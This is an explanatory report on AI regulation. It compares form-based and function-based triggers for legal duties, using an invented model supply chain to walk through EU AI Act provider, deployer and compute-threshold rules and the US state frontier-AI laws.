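# Triggering AI obligations by function or by legal form

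## What does it mean to trigger an AI duty by function or by legal form?

Laws on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) impose duties, such as documenting how a model was trained, testing it for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents. None of these laws binds everyone who works with AI, so legislators must specify when a duty arises and who owes it. They can do this by legal form, such as a firm's registered status, the title a contract gives it or the purpose stated in a manual, or by function, meaning what the firm or its system actually does. The choice matters because a firm can usually change its paperwork more easily than its conduct.

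*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, describes the drafting problem as determining "which entities must comply with which obligations", so drafters have to decide both whom the law covers and what it requires of them.

### The trigger and the duty-bearer

The trigger is the fact that makes a legal duty arise, such as training a model above a set size. The duty-bearer is the person or firm that must carry out the duty. Often the duty falls on whoever performs the triggering act, as when a law requires the developer who trains a large model to test it. But a law could also make the use of AI in hiring the trigger and require the software's maker, rather than the employer, to check the software for bias.

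Drafters have good reason to separate what triggers a duty from who must perform it, because the firm that triggers the duty may be badly placed to perform it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a developer that can record the known biases in its training data but probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank using the model in Frankfurt and one using it in London. Moving every duty downstream creates problems too. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), software suppliers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end-users, and risk management suffers when the responsible party lacks practical control.

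Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, distinguish a law's trigger from its substance, which is what the duty-bearer must do, and point out that the two can differ in kind. For instance, training a single very large model could trigger duties that cover the whole company, including its internal governance and its defences against sabotage by staff.

### An invented supply chain

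Training sets a model's numerical parameters, which engineers call weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The paper offers these definitions because its review of more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents found the boundary between the two often ambiguous, even though laws give different duties to the makers of each. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP.

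The chain starts with Alder Labs, which has $300 million in annual revenue and belongs to a corporate group with $5 billion. Alder trains a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, with 3×10^26 FLOP. It publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. Alder cannot recall the copies and may never learn who uses them or for what.

Birch, a contractor, fine-tunes Alder's model on the instructions of a third firm, Cedar. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to make it better at a particular job. Birch uses 5×10^23 FLOP, one six-hundredth of the compute that Alder used. Cedar publishes the fine-tuned model under its own name, and Dale, an employer, uses it to rank job applicants.

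Cedar could instead have used distillation, in which a developer trains a new, usually smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model has its own weights and perhaps a low compute count, though much of its ability comes from the original.

This four-party arrangement is fairly ordinary. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) treats a firm that fine-tunes someone else's system and then deploys it as the "minimally complex case", and says the lines between actors in such chains are often blurry.

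### Form-based and function-based tests

Whether an AI duty applies depends on labels, contracts or corporate structure under a form-based test, and on what a firm or system actually does under a function-based test.

European privacy law triggers some duties by function. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes controllers, who determine why and how to process personal data, from processors, who handle the data on a controller's behalf. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) describes both as "functional concepts". A firm's status depends in principle on what it actually does in a specific situation, not on its formal designation in a contract, and the allocation of roles is "not negotiable". A processor that exceeds its instructions and starts to set its own purposes becomes a controller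 for that processing.

The Board does accept that contract terms can help identify the controller, but they do not always settle the matter. So the two kinds of test differ in practice when a contract disagrees with the facts. Suppose the contract between Birch and Cedar names Birch as "the developer", but Cedar's instructions determined what the model was for. Under a form-based test, Birch is the developer without further inquiry, whereas under a function-based test the clause is one piece of evidence, which Cedar's instructions may well outweigh.

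Financial regulators have debated the same choice for longer. The Group of Thirty (G30), in *The Structure of Financial Supervision* (2008), compared supervision in 17 jurisdictions. Under what it calls the institutional approach, a firm's legal status as a bank, a broker-dealer or an insurance company essentially determines which regulator oversees it. Under the functional approach, the regulator depends on the business the firm does, "without regard to its legal status". The institutional approach became a problem as firms of different status came to do comparable business under different rules. But the functional approach works only if activities fall into clear enough categories, and many financial products mix banking, insurance and securities. AI has similar borderline cases. Alder clearly developed a model, but whether Birch's short burst of extra training "develops" a model or merely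 adjusts one depends on how the drafter defines the category.

### The possible triggers

Legislators can choose among at least five kinds of trigger. The rules in the table are invented and about as simple as rules of their kinds can be.

| Trigger | Example of a rule | What settles it | Result in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual or corporate label | Covers whoever the contract names as developer | Form | Birch or Cedar, as they agree |
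| Factual role | Covers whoever decides what a modified model is for | Fact | Cedar |
| Feature of the firm | Covers AI developers with revenue above $500 million | Fact, within a corporate boundary | Alder, but only if the group's revenue counts |
| Feature of the model | Covers models above 10^26 FLOP | Fact | Alder's model, and Cedar's version if Alder's training counts towards it |
| Use | Covers systems for ranking job applicants | Fact or form, depending on whether actual use or stated purpose counts | Dale's system, if actual use counts |

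In the fourth row, whether Cedar's version crosses the threshold depends on which compute is counted. If only the fine-tuning counts, the total is 5×10^23 FLOP, or 1/200 of the threshold. If everything that went into the weights counts, the total is 3.005×10^26 FLOP, about three times the threshold.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts triggers differently, into four kinds of threshold: properties of the developer, such as head count; costs, including training compute; properties of the model, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities; and impact, such as the number of commercial users. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat compute as a property of the model. That classification is more convenient here because the compute figure stays with the model when the weights change hands.

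### Why "entity-based" does not mean "form-based"

Entity-based regulation applies to a whole firm because of its features. Activity-based regulation, which includes rules on particular uses of AI, applies to anyone who carries out a given activity. This distinction is separate from the one between legal form and function. An entity-based rule can be functional, even though companies are created by law, and an activity-based rule can be formal.

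Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative trigger covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The rule is entity-based, because crossing that threshold brings the whole firm into the regime, but whether a firm crosses it depends on the firm's activity rather than its label. The covered research is "any activity intended to develop or train" advanced models with the express or foreseeable aim of broad, human-like ability. A company that does that work on that scale is covered even if it calls itself a cloud provider, a hedge fund or a charity.

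Legal form still matters to a spending threshold, because someone has to decide which companies count as part of the entity. Alder's revenue is $300 million if only its own accounts count and $5 billion if affiliates are included, meaning companies that control Alder, that Alder controls or that share its owner. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that developers might split spending among several companies, but answer that courts and regulators already have doctrines for looking through such structures. How well a spending threshold tracks function therefore depends on its rule for corporate groups.

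A use-based rule can go wrong the other way, by relying on a label instead of the actual use. In the EU AI Act, much depends on a system's "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider (roughly, the firm that markets the system under its own name) states in its instructions, sales material and documentation. The provider therefore chooses the text that the test starts from. If Cedar's manual describes a general document assistant, the stated purpose stays the same even when Dale feeds the system job applications. The Act partly remedies this, since a downstream firm that changes the purpose so that the system becomes high-risk can itself become the provider.

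A function-based trigger depends on facts, but they may be the wrong facts. Training compute is a factual measure, yet *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* finds it a weak predictor of risk, partly because it doesn't measure how a developer distributes a model or how widely people adopt it.

### Regulatory arbitrage and evasion

Some firms respond to legal rules with regulatory arbitrage, which means restructuring an activity to get lighter legal treatment while its substance and risk stay much the same. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) describes it as targeting the gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its legal treatment. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) defines it more broadly, as structuring activity to take advantage of gaps or differences in the law, and gives the example of Uber and other platforms arranging for their workers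 to count as non-employees. The narrower sense suits the study of triggers better because it excludes changes that reduce risk. If Alder responds to a compute threshold by training a weaker and safer model, it has changed its behaviour because of the law, but it has also lowered the risk, so the change is not arbitrage in this sense.

Partnoy's main point is that regulatory arbitrage does not close the price gap it exploits. In ordinary financial arbitrage, traders buy the cheaper version of an asset and sell the more expensive one until the prices meet. In his example of a gap created by regulation, a bank holds a $100 share and bears a capital charge of 1%, so the position costs $101. An economically equivalent derivative carries a charge of 0.5% and costs $100.50. The 50-cent difference remains until the rule changes, however much anyone trades. By the same logic, a badly drawn AI trigger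 would keep rewarding firms for restructuring.

Unlike arbitrage, evasion involves breaking the law, and the firm usually hides it. Suppose a statute covers developers with revenue above $500 million and counts each company separately. Alder's parent engages in arbitrage if it moves its AI laboratory out of the main business and into Alder, while the same staff keep training the same models on the same chips. If a statute instead covers models above 10^26 FLOP, Alder commits evasion by reporting a third of the compute it used.

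In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) study conduct close to the border of legality, which they call "avoision". They count a manoeuvre only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent, and makes economic sense for the firm. For example, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to get similar qualities in plants that fell outside the definition. But it is not always clear whether a scheme complies with the letter of the law, and Partnoy objects to scholars who call regulatory arbitrage "perfectly legal". Firms differ in how strongly they believe their own schemes are legal, and since few disputes reach a judge, a scheme can survive for years without anyone having established that it was lawful. Partnoy wants scholars to consider, among other things, whether the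 people behind a transaction reasonably believed that it deserved the lighter treatment.

The choice between form and function also changes what counts as a breach. Under a form-based test, the clause that names Birch as the developer shifts the duty to Birch, and Cedar has done nothing unlawful. Under a function-based test, the clause may not shift the duty at all, in which case Cedar is in breach if it relies on the clause and skips the work. Function-based tests leave less room for lawful relabelling, but a firm that misreads its own position may break the law without meaning to.

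### Criteria for comparing triggers

A trigger should first of all resist arbitrage, which is a matter of how much a firm would have to change in reality to escape it. This depends partly on whether outsiders can check the fact that triggers the duty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that letting firms decide for themselves whether an AI rule applies to them may produce "widespread null compliance", and cites New York's experience with such a rule.

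A trigger that is hard to evade can still miss the risk it is meant to cover, so its coverage needs to be judged separately. The same report cautions against generic measures of company size, such as head count, because they could leave out a small developer of an influential model (it names the Chinese company DeepSeek) and bring in a huge established firm that is only trying AI out. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* likewise criticizes the EU's process-based approach for covering both too much and too little.

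Predictability is whether a firm can tell in advance that a duty will apply, which depends largely on when the relevant facts become known. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it gets test results only once the model exists and learns of the model's wider impact only after release. Rules on handling training data are of little use if the developer finds out a year after training ended that they applied. Labels are predictable because the parties can read their contract on the day they sign it, while a factual role may stay uncertain until a regulator or court has reviewed the evidence.

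Firms and the state also face costs. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that bringing some AI systems into line with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000. Finding out whether a rule applies also costs money, even when the trigger is a single number. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether training compute should include the operations that generated artificial training data, or those that a developer repeated after a run failed. Each such question needs a legal answer, and then someone has to audit the figures. This is partly why the California working group would use compute, if at all, as a cheap first filter and reserve closer, more expensive scrutiny for the firms it catches.

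## How does the EU AI Act decide who is a provider and who is a deployer?

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places most of its duties on providers and fewer on deployers. It uses a mixture of tests to assign these roles. Provider status depends partly on whether a firm developed the system, which is a question of fact, and partly on whose name the system carries. The heaviest duties also depend on a purpose that the provider itself writes down.

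Only part of the Act applies so far. The EU amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments apply from 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas of use, such as employment and education, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI safety components in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already in service on those dates are exempt from the rules unless their design later changes significantly.

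The timetable for general-purpose models did not change. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. So Alder already has duties as the maker of a general-purpose model, but nobody yet has high-risk duties for the system Dale uses to rank applicants.

### Provider and deployer

The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a provider as a person, company or public body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. The definition applies whether or not anyone pays.

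The words "has ... developed" extend the first condition to work that a firm hands to a contractor. In the invented chain, Birch did the training for Cedar, which published the result under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a similar example, in which a firm that has another firm develop a model on its behalf and places that model on the market is the provider. A website that only hosts the upload is not a provider. When a consortium commissions a model, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. If Cedar's version counts as a new model, Cedar would be its provider even if a contract named Birch as "the developer", because the definition has no exception for contracts.

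*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the definition does not specify how much control over or involvement in outsourced development makes a customer the provider. If Cedar chose the training data and decided what the model was for, it plainly had the model developed. If Cedar bought a nearly finished product from Birch and asked only for two changes and a new logo, it is hard to say that Cedar had the model developed, although the separate rule on branding, discussed below, may make it the provider anyway.

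"Placing on the market" means the first supply in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and a free download can qualify. The provider's location is irrelevant, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms for the amended text. "Putting into service" includes supply for the firm's own use, so an employer that builds a hiring tool for its own staff can be a provider even if it has no customers.

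A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. This definition does not depend on names. Dale uses the system to rank applicants, so it is a deployer even if its contract with Cedar calls it something else. A firm can be both a provider and a deployer, and Mayer Brown observes that companies frequently are.

The provider is normally one legal person, so a corporate group may contain several providers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also has exclusive competence, with some exceptions, to supervise systems built on such a model when one provider made both. The Omnibus has now extended this competence to cases where the model and the system come from different providers in the same undertaking, roughly a corporate group. This changes who supervises the companies but not which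 of them is the provider.

### High-risk classification and intended purpose

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that needs third-party safety checks under listed EU laws, or a safety component of such a product. It may also have a use listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of CV-sorting software for recruitment. Both classifications depend on the intended purpose that the provider states for the system.

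The Omnibus gave providers more control over what counts as a safety component. Under its recitals (the explanatory text before the articles), the provider determines whether a system has a safety function by deciding whether the system is meant to avert or reduce dangers to people or property. Systems meant only to assist users, optimise performance or improve efficiency have no safety function.

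Yet the same regulation also contains a rule that does not depend only on a system's stated purpose. The Omnibus bans AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaches the ban if it markets a system intended to generate such material, or if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The second condition can apply even if the system's manual describes only harmless uses. Legislators can evidently base a trigger on what a system does when they think the harm is serious enough.

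The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the intended purpose of systems that a provider presents as broadly applicable. If the provider's materials do not consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would deem the intended purpose to include those uses, and the system would be high-risk. This applies in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it.

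Suppose Cedar packages its model as an office assistant. If its website shows the assistant sorting CVs, the product is high-risk even if the terms of service forbid use in hiring. It is also high-risk if Cedar advertises it for any office task and excludes nothing. But if Cedar rules out hiring clearly and concretely in all its materials, the product is not high-risk, however well it would rank applicants. Under the draft, more kinds of documents and conduct therefore count as evidence of purpose, and the system's capabilities also matter, but the purpose still depends on how the provider presents the product. How customers like Dale use it matters under a different rule, Article 25.

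The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, took comments until 23 June. It was still a draft when Mayer Brown described it at the end of July.

Even a system with a listed purpose can fall outside the high-risk category if the provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. In Mayer Brown's summary of the draft, pointing a human to relevant data may be preparatory, but giving a specific recommendation or evaluation is a "decisive role". A tool that writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a human could be exempt, but one that generates the required qualifications would be high-risk. A tool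 that filters and ranks candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main input to the decision. Dale's use would be hard to classify as preparatory.

The provider classifies the system itself, before any authority has reviewed it. It must document its reasoning and register the system. A market surveillance authority that disagrees can challenge the classification and require corrective measures (Schnurr 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*).

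### When another firm becomes the provider

Provider status can move after a system is on the market. The European Commission's text of *Article 25*, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, sets out three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties:

- it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
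- it makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The branding rule is formal in two respects. A new logo triggers it even if the software is identical, and it applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations otherwise. So if Dale resells a hiring system under its own brand, its contract with the original maker can leave the provider's obligations with that maker. Article 25 doesn't specify how far a regulator must respect such a contract if, for example, the firm that accepted the duties fails to perform them. The other two routes to becoming a provider have no such proviso, and a firm that rebuilds or repurposes a system cannot contract out of its new role. The GDPR also differs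 from the branding rule, since parties cannot negotiate who is a data controller.

The second route depends on what counts as a substantial modification. The change must happen after the system is on the market or in service, and the provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the initial conformity assessment, which is the process of showing that the system meets the high-risk requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, though Schnurr notes that EU product guidance does not require firms to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

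This test looks at how the system changed, but it measures the change against the first provider's paperwork, so it isn't purely a test of function. A customer who retrains a system on new data hasn't made a substantial modification if the vendor's assessment already covered that retraining, but may become the provider if it didn't. Schnurr therefore describes the breadth of the initial assessment as a strategic choice for providers, since it determines who along the chain will bear the burden of reassessment.

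The third route requires no technical change. If Cedar sells a document assistant and consistently excludes hiring from its intended uses, but Dale sets it up to filter job applicants, Dale gives the system a new purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Here the Act does respond to what a firm does with a system, although someone still has to decide when a use amounts to a new purpose.

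Under a separate rule for physical products, a manufacturer becomes the provider of a high-risk safety component if the component is sold with the product under the manufacturer's name, or is put into service under that name later.

### What the first provider still owes

Once one of the three routes applies, the first provider stops being the provider of that specific system. It must still cooperate closely with the new provider by supplying necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance. In June 2026, before the Omnibus became law, Schnurr complained that the scope of this duty was unsettled. The amended article partly resolves this by listing three things the first provider must provide where relevant: technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including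 for testing and validation.

The first provider has no duty to cooperate if it has made clear that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. Together with the draft guidelines, this rule means that a well-drafted exclusion keeps Cedar's assistant out of the high-risk category, makes Dale the provider if Dale uses the assistant for hiring anyway, and relieves Cedar of the duty to help Dale comply. The article requires only that the provider be clear, and Schnurr asks what form the restriction must take and whether the provider must back it with technical safeguards.

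Cedar may still have a duty under Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a system, model, tool or component for it to agree in writing on the information and assistance the provider needs. Article 25(4) makes no exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk use, so Schnurr finds it unclear whether a supplier released from the first duty must still meet this one.

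The Act makes an exception for tools and components that a supplier makes public under a free and open-source licence, but not for general-purpose models. It therefore appears to require Alder to have a written agreement with any firm that builds a high-risk system on its model. It is hard to see how Alder could make one with people who downloaded the weights without contacting it.

### Recruitment cases

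Schnurr wrote his paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, in a series that had support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. His recruitment cases are invented, but they show where the rules are clear and where they are not.

In the first, a retailer buys a high-risk system that screens job applications. The vendor assessed it for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's human resources department later uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to amount to a substantial modification if the vendor had not anticipated them. The retailer would then become the provider.

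He then takes away most of the changes and looks at smaller ones:

- The retailer applies the unmodified system to all its vacancies, not just entry-level jobs.
- The HR department periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its performance across demographic groups.
- The department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using settings that the vendor supplied.
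- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, which significantly changes its accuracy.

None of these four cases has a certain answer. The first stays within one listed use, recruitment, but goes beyond the jobs for which the vendor assessed the system. The second, retraining, is easier to defend if the vendor planned for it. The third is hard to decide because the vendor built the settings for customers to use, yet a lower cut-off can change who gets an interview without anyone changing the code. In the fourth, the retailer has done nothing and the vendor is already the provider, so the only question is whether the vendor needs a new assessment.

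Schnurr wants the Commission to publish criteria and lists of examples, and generally to leave routine updates alone. He also suggests considering a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial one. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

The second set of cases involves a general-purpose chat system that its maker has not marketed as high-risk. In the first case, a company connects to it through a programming interface and builds a recruiting tool that takes a job description and a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr considers it clear that the company has changed the system's purpose and is now the provider of a high-risk system. In the other case, the company only licenses the chat system as a general assistant for all employees. HR staff still rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise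 CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of skills and experience. It is much less clear here that anyone has changed the system's purpose, because nobody decided to deploy a recruitment system.

A low threshold here would turn many ordinary employers into providers, who must carry out conformity assessments on software they did not write. But if the threshold were high, a company could run much of its screening through a chatbot as long as no manager called it a screening tool. Schnurr worries more about the first outcome, because general-purpose systems are designed for many uses. He also raises questions about AI agents that begin doing high-risk tasks on their own, which belong in the later discussion of shared responsibility.

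Schnurr assumes that the chat system is not high-risk when the company gets it. Under the Commission's draft, however, the system would already be high-risk if its maker presented it as broadly applicable and excluded no uses, and the maker would be the provider. The third route could not then make the employer the provider, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk. Whether the employer or the maker is the provider could therefore depend on the maker's sales material, even if the HR staff use the system in exactly the same way.

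### The compute lines for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply regardless of what systems people later build from them. All providers of such models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Unless an exemption applies, they must keep technical documentation for authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, and appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable class, must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

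Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute. The criterion is only indicative, and what a model can actually do overrides it. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, while a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

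The second threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. The law presumes that a model trained with more compute than this matches the most advanced models in capability, and so poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training starts. It may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that safeguards have made the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of complying with the duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Alder's model was trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, thirty times the threshold.

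The European Commission at least partly answers Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions about what to count. It counts the compute used to generate artificial training data that is not publicly accessible, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers need not count safety testing, or exploratory research that only teaches their staff something. In distillation, the compute that trained the original model does not count either, so Alder's 3×10^26 FLOP would not count toward a model that Cedar distilled from Alder's. The Commission allows estimates an error margin of 30%.

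The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the official publication page, gave the publication date as 18 July 2025 and showed no revision as of May 2026. Mayer Brown mentions guidelines on general-purpose AI published on 18 July 2026 and, further down the same update, others issued on 28 April 2026. It describes the same 10^23 threshold as the 2025 guidelines, so the July date looks wrong by one year. Schnurr still cited the 2025 version in June 2026, and nothing here points to a revision that year, although the Commission says it will update the guidelines as the technology and market change.

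### The one-third rule for modified models

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. According to the Commission, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The threshold is relative because the same additional training data takes more compute to process in a larger model.

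The threshold is a third of Alder's 3×10^26 FLOP, or 10^26 FLOP. Birch used 5×10^23 FLOP in its work for Cedar, which is 1/200 of the threshold, so under this criterion Cedar does not become the provider of a new general-purpose model.

A modifier may not know how much compute was used to train the original model. The European Commission's FAQ lists computational resources among the information a provider keeps for authorities, but not among the information it gives to downstream firms. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, a fallback threshold applies: one third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

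| What the modifier knows | Threshold for the modification | Birch's 5×10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original used 3×10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 1/200 of the threshold |
| Compute unknown, original has systemic risk | About 3.3×10^24 FLOP | 15% of the threshold |
| Compute unknown, original has no systemic risk | About 3.3×10^22 FLOP | 15 times the threshold |

The fallback can change whether a modifier becomes a provider. Suppose the original model had used 9×10^24 FLOP, just under the systemic-risk line. If Birch knew this, its threshold would be 3×10^24 FLOP, and its work would fall well below it. The same work would make Birch a provider if it could not find out the figure, because its threshold would then be about 3.3×10^22 FLOP. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask for the figure, as do firms that want others to build on their models to publish it.

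A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on fairly limited duties if the original model has no systemic risk. As the new provider, it documents only its own modification, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, so does the modified model, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties. The Commission argues that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would alter the risk.

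The rule binds only downstream actors, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) stresses. If Alder spends another 1.5×10^26 FLOP on its model, half the original amount, the guidelines treat the result as the same model at a later stage of its lifecycle. If Cedar does exactly the same training, the result is a new model with a new provider. Work that Birch does on Alder's behalf counts as Alder's. There is some justification for this difference, because Alder already has a provider's duties and must keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date, whereas Cedar has no such duties until the rule applies to it. But a regulator must therefore first establish who modified the model. The Commission would decide that case by case, and who controls the weights may be an important factor. If Cedar had fine-tuned through an online service while Alder kept the weights on its own servers, Alder might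 count as the modifier.

The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the compute criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking. Most firms that fine-tune a model will therefore have no obligations under the model rules. The later discussion of triggers covers whether compute is a good measure of a significant change.

The system rules can still apply. Cedar has published only a model, so someone has to add an interface and instructions before Dale can rank applicants with it. If Dale does this for its own use, it may be the provider of a high-risk system under the basic definition, because it developed a system and put it into service. If Cedar supplies a finished assistant and Dale repurposes it to rank applicants, Dale becomes the provider under Article 25. If Cedar sells the assistant for hiring, or for all uses without exclusions, Cedar is the provider and Dale remains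 a deployer. Birch's 1/600 does not affect who the provider is in any of these cases.

### Excluding the EU market

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer outside the EU can count as a model's provider even if it never sells the model there. Suppose Alder supplies its model to Cedar outside the EU, and Cedar builds it into a hiring product that it sells in France. The guidelines treat Alder's model as placed on the EU market once Cedar's product enters that market, and they treat Alder as the model's provider.

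Alder can avoid this by excluding, "in a clear and unequivocal way", the model's distribution and use on the EU market, including its integration into systems meant for that market. Cedar then becomes the provider of the model as well as of its own product. Since the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Cedar would presumably owe the systemic-risk duties for it, even though Cedar did not train it and may never have seen its training data.

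Cedar could use the weights unchanged and still become the provider, because of a restriction that Alder wrote. The one-third rule spares some firms because they have changed the model only a little, but the exclusion rule can give the full set of duties to a firm that has changed nothing. The Commission says it aims to ensure that every general-purpose model used in the EU complies with the Act, which requires some firm within the EU's reach to be responsible. But an exclusion clause does not make that firm any better able to carry out the duties.

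### The open-source exemption

A provider that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence does not have to keep technical documentation for authorities, prepare information for downstream firms or appoint an EU representative. The Commission justifies these exemptions by the benefits of open models for research and innovation and by the transparency that publication already brings. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because publishing weights reveals little about that data.

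A model counts as open-source under the Act only if its licence allows anyone to access, use, modify and redistribute it, and the provider publishes the weights together with information on the model's architecture and use. A licence doesn't qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of monthly users. Narrow safety restrictions are acceptable if they are proportionate and don't discriminate.

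The provider must not charge for the model either. The Commission also treats a model as monetised if users can reach it only on the provider's own website, where they see paid advertisements, or if they have to buy support to make it work. Requiring users to hand over personal data generally counts too, unless the provider processes the data strictly for security. The provider may still sell optional support or premium tools as long as the model remains free to use.

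The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so it does not help Alder. Even if its licence met every condition, Alder would owe the same duties at 3×10^26 FLOP as a company that keeps its weights secret, unless it persuaded the Commission that its model was not among the most advanced.

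## Which developers do American frontier AI laws cover?

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models. These laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP of compute, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Branding and stated purpose, which often determine obligations under the EU AI Act, don't affect whether a developer is covered. Developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million have heavier obligations.

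California acted first when Governor Newsom approved the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law is in force. The California State Assembly's analysis describes it as much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment that rewrote it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027 and publish a safety framework from 1 January 2028.

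### The compute trigger

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), uses the same words. The Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, puts the verbs in the present tense, "trains, or initiates the training of".

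A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so a model that only forecasts the weather would not be covered, however much compute went into it. The definitions make no exception for open weights, so Alder, with its 3×10^26 operations, is a frontier developer in all three states. New York also requires that the model be developed, deployed or operated at least partly in that state.

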